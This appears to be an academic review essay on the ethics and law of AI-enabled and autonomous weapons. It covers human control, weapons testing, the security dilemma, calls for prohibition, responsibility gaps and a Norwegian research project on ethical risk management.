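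The problem depends on how old the information is, not how many targets the operator has approved. It also arises when a person picks a single target for a slow missile, but may hardly arise when an automatic system guards a closed base for five minutes. Davidovic can therefore still say that there is nothing special about defining a class of targets. But her argument supports weapons of this kind only where civilians are unlikely to appear, or where the weapon can detect them and hold its fire.

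Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, reaches a similar position in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He would permit an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but thinks it may take decades or never happen for close fighting in dense cities.

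Like Davidovic, Heller treats the human's role as an empirical matter. Automation bias makes a system's inaccurate recommendations dangerous, but when the recommendations are accurate, a person may do harm through "undertrust", by rejecting good advice, much as Davidovic's test staff did. Heller also requires the state that wants to use the weapon to show that it meets the standard, a rule that Davidovic's 2022 article lacks. Reliable comparisons between soldiers and machines are scarce, so without this rule an army could simply assert that its system works better alone.

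### A decision for each death

One objection to Davidovic's 2022 argument is that every person killed in war is owed a human decision. If that is right, the argument fails, because even with better sensors and data, defining a class of targets does not amount to deciding about the particular man with the rocket launcher. Davidovic's 2023 paper describes dignity in almost these terms, although she reports the position without endorsing it.

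Heller replies to two critics, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who come close to this objection. They doubt that programming a system in advance, when nobody can know its exact effects, is the same as deciding in the moment to kill. Heller answers that it is ethically problematic to reject a weapon even if it would cause fewer civilian deaths and less needless suffering among soldiers. This answer is strong when the weapon would save lives, but it doesn't apply when the human and the machine would do equally well. Davidovic's claim covers that case too, because she sees no moral reason to add a human who makes no difference to the results.

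She could have given a better reply in the article. An officer who orders artillery fire on an enemy position usually doesn't make a separate decision about each soldier there. If dignity requires such a decision, much of ordinary warfare violates it, not only the use of autonomous weapons. Some defenders of dignity may accept that. Others would have to explain why defining people by their location is acceptable when a gun crew fires but not when a machine does.

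DiNapoli tries to show what a human adds with the example of an autonomous Reaper drone following enemy fighters through a city. The software fires on a quiet street and kills some civilians, which is lawful because the attack is proportionate. A person might have waited until the fighters were a block further on, where they would have been alone. DiNapoli thinks people must take part in a war to recognise the humanity of those on the other side.

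The example is moving, but it supports Davidovic at least as much as DiNapoli. If people would have waited and spared the civilians, human control improves the outcome, and by her standard the human should stay. An engineer could also program the drone to wait. To show that dignity matters apart from outcomes, DiNapoli would need a case in which the same people die either way and it still matters who decided.

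Davidovic's remark about facial recognition raises a difficulty for her position. If she objects to killer robots that recognise faces because they make mistakes, her objection should disappear once they become accurate enough. If she would object even to one that made no mistakes, she must think something matters besides results, and that could be close to what defenders of dignity mean. She doesn't specify which objection she holds in the 2022 article.

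### Control without the loop

DiNapoli also wants to abandon the phrase "human in the loop", because it doesn't distinguish a person who understands a decision from one who presses a button whenever a light comes on. He keeps "meaningful human control", which he defines as a human's ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can exercise it in design and testing, in operation or in supervision, and less involvement at one stage calls for more at another. He compares this to a father who lets his own well-taught child walk up to a busy road but stays ready to grab the hand of a neighbour's child.

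DiNapoli cites Davidovic's 2022 article as an example of scholars who equate meaningful human control with a human in the loop. The sentence he quotes does equate them, but her discussion of Aegis shows that she knows the difference. DiNapoli and Davidovic both accept that people can exercise control before a weapon is launched, but they differ on how often control is available. DiNapoli answers the objection that no human can keep up with the machine's data by saying that a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument. But a conductor can hear a wrong note, and the operator of several hundred drones may have no similar way to notice an error.

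In April 2026 Davidovic described a case in which she thinks humans do lose control. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* concerns agents built on large language models that combine battlefield data from drones, radar, intercepted messages and other sources. Such an agent interprets the commander's request, divides it into smaller tasks, sends sensors to look for more information and decides when to consult a human. If a commander asks it to find the truck carrying a hostage, the agent determines which evidence the commander will see.

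Davidovic now argues that human judgement must, at a minimum, form part of the explanation of why an attack happened. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left his alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the charge. For the same reason, she thinks a human's final approval of a target is "window-dressing" when an agent has selected the evidence. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the AI company Anthropic, which refused in February to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. It suggests that having a human authorise each strike may not be a sufficient safeguard.

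This minimum fits her earlier defence of weapons like HARPY, because an operator who defines a class of targets supplies the main reason that the weapon strikes one of them. But a commander using a language-model agent supplies a goal that the software then interprets, so the commander's words may explain little about why one truck was hit and not another.

She argues that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data for lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions, but she rejects a ban as unrealistic because armies are already adopting them. She recommends that governments rely less on human approval and more on new testing methods and on software limits that no language model can reinterpret. A supporter of a ban could answer that many treaties looked unrealistic before states signed them, and that her own argument is one of the better reasons to seek a ban.

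## Testing, responsibility and the Oslo project

Three years before she called for new ways of testing language-model agents, Davidovic wrote with Mitt Regan of Georgetown Law about how armies should test AI-enabled weapons in general. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) start from *jus ante bellum*, the part of just war theory that deals with preparing for war. They accept that a state may keep an army to protect people's basic rights and may invest in AI-enabled weapons for the same reason. But they hold that it must prepare in ways that limit the risk of going to war unjustly or fighting unjustly.

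They derive two duties from this. Before deploying an AI-enabled weapon, a state must test it rigorously and review whether it can comply with international law. The state must also avoid frightening other states into deploying untested weapons of their own. Davidovic led the writing on testing, and Regan led the writing on other states' reactions. Both duties extend to software that only recognises objects or advises a person, because such software can shape what an officer believes before the officer decides to fire.

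### Why these weapons are hard to test

Regan and Davidovic single out two features of AI-enabled weapons. The first is brittleness, which means a system works only in the circumstances its developers prepared it for. A vision system trained on armoured vehicles in summer fields may fail in snow, and its operators may not notice. The second is opacity, which means the system cannot explain its output in terms a person can follow. An officer who learns only that a vehicle is "hostile" can't tell whether the software responded to its gun or to the mud on its sides.

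These faults could help start a war. In a tense border crisis, a brittle system may do something that no commander intended, and the other side may assume it was deliberate and shoot back. During a war, a small accident could escalate before anyone can step in, especially if both sides' systems are responding to each other.

They propose testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as the remedy. Verification checks that a weapon meets the buyer's specifications, and validation checks that a weapon meeting those specifications would do what the buyer needs. A truck detector that finds 95 percent of trucks might pass verification but fail validation if the army needed to tell military trucks from grain trucks.

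Regan and Davidovic describe the range of scenarios to test as immense, if not infinite, and some arithmetic shows why. A weapon that makes a grave error once in every 1,000 uses still has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without one:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testers therefore need about 3,000 error-free trials to rule out that error rate with 95 percent confidence. If the weapon is brittle, those trials cover only the setting in which they took place. If weather, terrain, light, season and camouflage each come in four varieties, there are 1,024 settings, and testing them all takes more than three million trials. Regan and Davidovic conclude that armies may have to accept some risk of failure and make sure that a weapon fails "gracefully", without harming anyone or endangering the wider operation.

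Regan and Davidovic also want testing to produce the right kind of trust. Following the scholars Heather Roff and David Danks, they distinguish confidence that a weapon will behave predictably from confidence that it will respect ethical principles. People trust one another to act ethically because they know each other's values, and a machine offers no obvious equivalent. They suggest building principles such as discrimination into the tests and telling operators that the testers have done so. That is sensible, but even better-chosen tests only give operators confidence that the weapon will behave predictably.

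### Five changes to testing

Regan and Davidovic propose testing a weapon throughout its life. An army should repeat some tests when the weapon moves to a new environment, and should decide when accumulated changes have in effect produced a new weapon that needs a full set of tests. They give no threshold for that decision, though the threshold would largely determine how much an army tests a weapon whose software changes every month.

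Developers train many military algorithms in simulated environments, but Regan and Davidovic prefer data from actual conditions when the risks are high. They also want armies to deploy weapons gradually, certifying a few functions first and allowing more unsupervised work as the evidence accumulates. They quote a comparison with medical residents, who take on riskier tasks step by step. But actual war conditions exist only in war, so some of the evidence would have to come from using the weapon near civilians. Unlike a resident's patients, who can ask for another doctor, those civilians could not opt out.

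Another proposal is that testers compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same task. Davidovic lacked this evidence in her 2022 article, where she argued that some weapons work better without a human in the loop. The evidence will be hard to get. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law at the Asser Institute, asks how anyone can compare the two when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo adds that an accuracy rate from one sample of data may not hold in new circumstances. An army could give soldiers and software the same recorded scenes to judge, but soldiers may judge differently under fire.

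Finally, Regan and Davidovic want test results to guide the training and certification of operators. They cite a plan by the US military's Joint AI Center to test the algorithm alone, the algorithm with a human, the whole integrated system, and the system with real users in real scenarios. Tests with humans would show how to present the machine's output to improve a person's judgement. Davidovic had warned a year earlier that, after such tests, developers may adjust a display until operators agree with it.

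### The security dilemma

Governments have good reason to test their weapons, since no commander wants one that is out of control. But fear of a rival can outweigh that reason. A security dilemma arises when one state's military investment makes others feel less safe, so they invest more too. It is worst when attack seems easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

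Regan and Davidovic think AI makes both conditions worse. A drone looks the same from outside whether or not it runs on AI, and any estimate of a rival's software soon goes out of date. AI also has so many military uses that outsiders can't keep track of them, and governments have little shared experience with these weapons to draw on in negotiations. Because machines act so fast, a government may believe that whoever strikes first will win.

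A simple game makes the reasoning clearer. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for one state, with 4 being the best.

| | Rival tests first | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests first** | 4 | 0 |
| **State deploys early** | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both to test. But a state that tests while its rival rushes gets nothing, so its choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival will test. Testing is better only if:

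4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3

A government that puts the chance at 60 percent will deploy early even though it would prefer both sides to test. Its rival, reasoning the same way, will also deploy early.

Most of the steps Regan and Davidovic recommend would raise *p*. States can publicly commit to testing, agree on definitions, and exchange information about how they assess weapons without revealing technical details. They can also tell each other how to limit where a system operates unsupervised and how to shut it down safely. Later they might adopt codes of conduct, allow some inspection, keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, and pledge to keep AI out of nuclear weapons.

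They also ask governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race" and describing their systems as a decisive advantage. The game suggests that this may matter more than the other steps, because confidence-building works much better on governments that fear each other than on one that expects to win. If a government believes that deploying early against a slower rival would bring victory, the 3 in the table might become a 5. Deploying early would then be better whatever the rival did, and reassurance would not change that.

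Regan and Davidovic call a public commitment to testing a "costly signal", and give as an example the ethical principles for AI that the US Defense Department adopted in 2020. A signal is costly if a government that didn't mean it would be unwilling to send it. A government can easily publish principles it doesn't mean. It would be less willing to delay a weapon for a year of tests, but rivals may be unable to see that the tests are happening, for the same reason that they can't see the AI. Inspection would help, and Regan and Davidovic suggest that outsiders might watch a system operate without seeing its algorithms, though they still wouldn't know whether its owners later changed the software.

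They acknowledge that sharing safety methods carries its own risk, because a rival that learns how to make its weapons reliable has more dangerous weapons. Each state has to weigh that risk against the danger of a rival with unreliable weapons.

### The case for prohibition

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which has opposed war since its founding in 1915, rejects this whole approach. In April 2025 it answered a request from the UN Secretary-General for views on military AI. Ray Acheson (2025), who wrote the submission, *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, calls prohibition of all military use of AI "the only responsible path" and thinks governance cannot hold back developers who seek profit and power.

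Part of the disagreement is about war itself. Regan and Davidovic assume that states may prepare to fight, while WILPF opposes all weapons and military spending, so some of Acheson's reasons will persuade only people who already share that view. Other reasons should trouble anyone who accepts *jus ante bellum*. Acheson argues that armed drones made war less dangerous for those who own them, because their operators sit thousands of miles from any retaliation, and that AI will lower the threshold for using force further.

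This argument applies even to well-tested weapons, because a reliable weapon that spares its owner's soldiers makes war more tempting than an unreliable one. Regan and Davidovic discuss accidents and misunderstandings as causes of unjust war, but they don't discuss a government that starts one because its well-tested weapons put fewer of its own soldiers at risk. By their own principle, a state would have to consider that possibility when it decides what to build.

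Acheson also says countries of the Global South are already becoming the places where richer states test and use these systems. This is a serious problem for gradual deployment, because the people who bear the risk of its early stages may live in a country that had no part in the decision.

If nobody can see whether a drone runs on AI, a ban would be hard to verify, and the same problem makes the security dilemma hard to escape. Banning all military AI, including the software that plans supply routes, would require far more intrusive inspection than the measures Regan and Davidovic propose. A ban on particular uses would be easier to define, and they suggest that states might agree on "red lines".

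### Who answers for a mistake

Acheson asks who should be punished when an AI system kills civilians, given that nobody can imprison a machine. This problem is usually called the responsibility gap, where an AI system does harm and there seems to be no one who can rightly be held responsible.

In *AI and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, an essay the Stockdale Center reposted in July 2025, Davidovic (2025) traces the problem to the way software narrows a person's choices. Her example is a pilot who observes a scene, gets oriented, decides and acts. Software may count the people on the ground, label some as civilians and estimate the chance that a strike will kill one of them. More advanced software may also propose other strikes and recommend one. Each step removes some options before the pilot has considered them. If the choice becomes narrow enough and the pilot cannot find out why, it is hard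 to say who is responsible for the strike or whether it was proportionate.

If a strike wrongly kills a civilian, the software may have mistaken her for a fighter, so that the officer acted on false information. This is a failure of discrimination. Or the software may have identified her correctly, and the officer, perhaps following its recommendation, wrongly judged that the target justified her death, which is a failure of proportionality. Different people may be at fault in the two cases, and without an explanation of the software's output, investigators may be unable to tell which one occurred.

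In a proposal she calls "sketchy", Davidovic sets out four legal conditions for using such software. It must make operations significantly more effective, by a numerical measure, and it must be explainable. Its error rates must be similar across protected groups, a condition much like the bias criteria in her auditing work. And clear rules must establish who is responsible for each decision the software makes or influences.

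According to Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Chief Ethics Officer Publishes Groundbreaking Research on Responsibility*, her article *Bridging Responsibility Gaps for Warfighting AI* (2025) distinguishes several gaps, ranging from opaque algorithms to decisions spread over many people. Explainability is the condition in her essay that addresses opacity. It helps when somebody is at fault and investigators can't find out who. When many people each made a small and reasonable contribution to a disaster, a perfect explanation may only confirm that nobody did anything very wrong. In those cases the rules have to assign responsibility, and an officer answers for the result because the army decided that beforehand.

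Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which pilots still took the blame after automated systems had taken over more of the flying. Similarly, an army could satisfy Davidovic's demand for a clear chain by naming the most junior operator as the responsible person. Davidovic's 2023 paper on human control offers some protection, because it requires the responsible person to understand the system well enough to be justified in relying on it. That would exclude an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target. One source told *+972 Magazine* that he typically spent that long on each person marked by Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza.

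### Bo on mistakes in targeting

Bo's article is a reply to Heller, who thinks people make too much of the responsibility gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if it is full of civilians. Heller argues that autonomous weapons create a problem only if they leave more deaths unpunished than soldiers' mistakes already do, and he expects the weapons to make fewer such mistakes.

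Bo accepts that the gap currently exists but argues against treating it as inevitable. She also doubts that human and machine errors can be counted separately, because most military AI works with people. Programmers, data labellers, testers, intelligence staff and commanders all influence the result.

An invented case shows how errors can build up. Suppose five people or systems contribute to each strike, each gets its part right 98 percent of the time, and any one error means hitting the wrong target. If the errors are independent, the probability that a strike is correct is:

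0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

If five people contribute to each strike and each has an error rate of 2 percent, about one strike in ten goes wrong. Asking which of the five is guilty may not produce an answer. It makes more sense to ask who approved a process with that total error rate, and whether they knew the rate when they approved it.

Bo thinks criminal law will have to move in this direction. War crimes in the conduct of hostilities often require direct intent, but she expects courts to rely more on whether a person knew of a risk or could have foreseen it. Since people increasingly supervise machines, she also expects more cases about failing to intervene. Proving causation will remain difficult, and with some opaque systems it may be impossible. She presents these as predictions because, when she wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

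*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) makes the more specific proposal that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" or "digital co-perpetrators", so that existing rules on command responsibility and on helping to commit a crime could apply. Under command responsibility, a superior is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that the superior knew or should have known about. The analogy is useful for the duty to prevent harm but weaker elsewhere, because a commander can't punish software, and software without intentions may not have committed any crime for the commander to prevent.

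Whatever form the law takes, a standard based on foreseeable risk makes testing more important. A commander who uses a weapon in heavy rain cannot easily plead ignorance if a test report shows that it mistakes tractors for military trucks in those conditions. Ignorance is a better excuse if nobody ran the test, which would give officials a reason not to test. The law would therefore have to punish the failure to test as well. Bo cites a partial solution suggested by the lawyer Paola Gaeta, under which individuals involved in developing or acquiring a weapon could be criminally responsible for seriously neglecting the legal review that treaty law requires.

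### The Oslo project

Assigning responsibility across a weapon's whole life requires knowing who makes which decisions, and companies and armies rarely publish that. Finding out is a large part of the project that Davidovic leads with Greg Reichberg at PRIO. Zaluska reported in February 2025 that the Research Council of Norway had granted 11.5 million kroner, about $1.03 million, for three years of work. PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons* gives a slightly longer period, from January 2025 to June 2028. *BABL AI Ethics Chief Awarded $1M Grant* (Werner, 2026), a BABL AI notice from January 2026, concerns the same grant.

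The researchers plan field work and interviews with developers to learn how people make decisions during development, testing, purchase and use. They want to use the findings to build an ethical framework and a toolkit. PRIO lists risk assessment tools for manufacturers, procurement teams, investors and users, and guidance for policymakers that would make the systems easier to audit.

The main partners are Norway's defence and foreign ministries, the Norwegian Red Cross and Georgetown University, where Regan works. *What We Do*, from Georgetown Law's Center on National Security, describes a project with the same approach, which divides a weapon's life into two systems. The first produces the weapon and makes it available to the military, and is meant to ensure that soldiers *can* use it ethically in the expected conditions. The second is the targeting process, which is meant to ensure that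 they *do*. This division helps investigators work out who is responsible for a failure. If a vision system fails in snow, they can ask whether the developers neglected to test it in snow or whether a commander ignored a warning that it hadn't been tested there.

The interviews should provide evidence that philosophers writing about these weapons usually lack, but developers who agree to talk to ethicists may be more careful than those who refuse. Davidovic is fairly optimistic about the industry. In Werner's 2026 notice for BABL AI, she says that most organisations want an ethical framework for their AI because they know it can go wrong. The notice also quotes her warning to *Iowa Magazine* that "when these things fail, they can fail on a grand scale". Acheson takes nearly the opposite view of developers, and interviews with volunteers are unlikely to settle which of them is right.

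PRIO presents her October 2025 Comment on human roles in AI warfare as part of the project. The Comment grew out of discussions at a conference on AI, security and ethics that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held in Geneva that year, so diplomats and officers are already discussing her proposals.

Elke Schwarz, one of the critics Heller answered, doubts that work of this kind can close the responsibility gap. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she argues that efforts to turn responsibility into design rules and lifecycle requirements are important but mostly concern compliance with the law, and that lawful conduct can still be unethical. She sees responsibility as a relation in which people answer to others, including those they harm. She would also ask whether present choices are leading to a more violent future.

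Her first criticism is only partly fair to Davidovic, who asks for more than legality and wants policymakers to state the moral purpose of human control. The question about a more violent future is harder for the Oslo project to answer. Regan and Davidovic raised a similar question in 2023, when they argued that a state is answerable for the fear its weapons cause in others. But the outcomes PRIO lists cover building, buying and using a weapon responsibly, and none deals with how a rival government will react to it.
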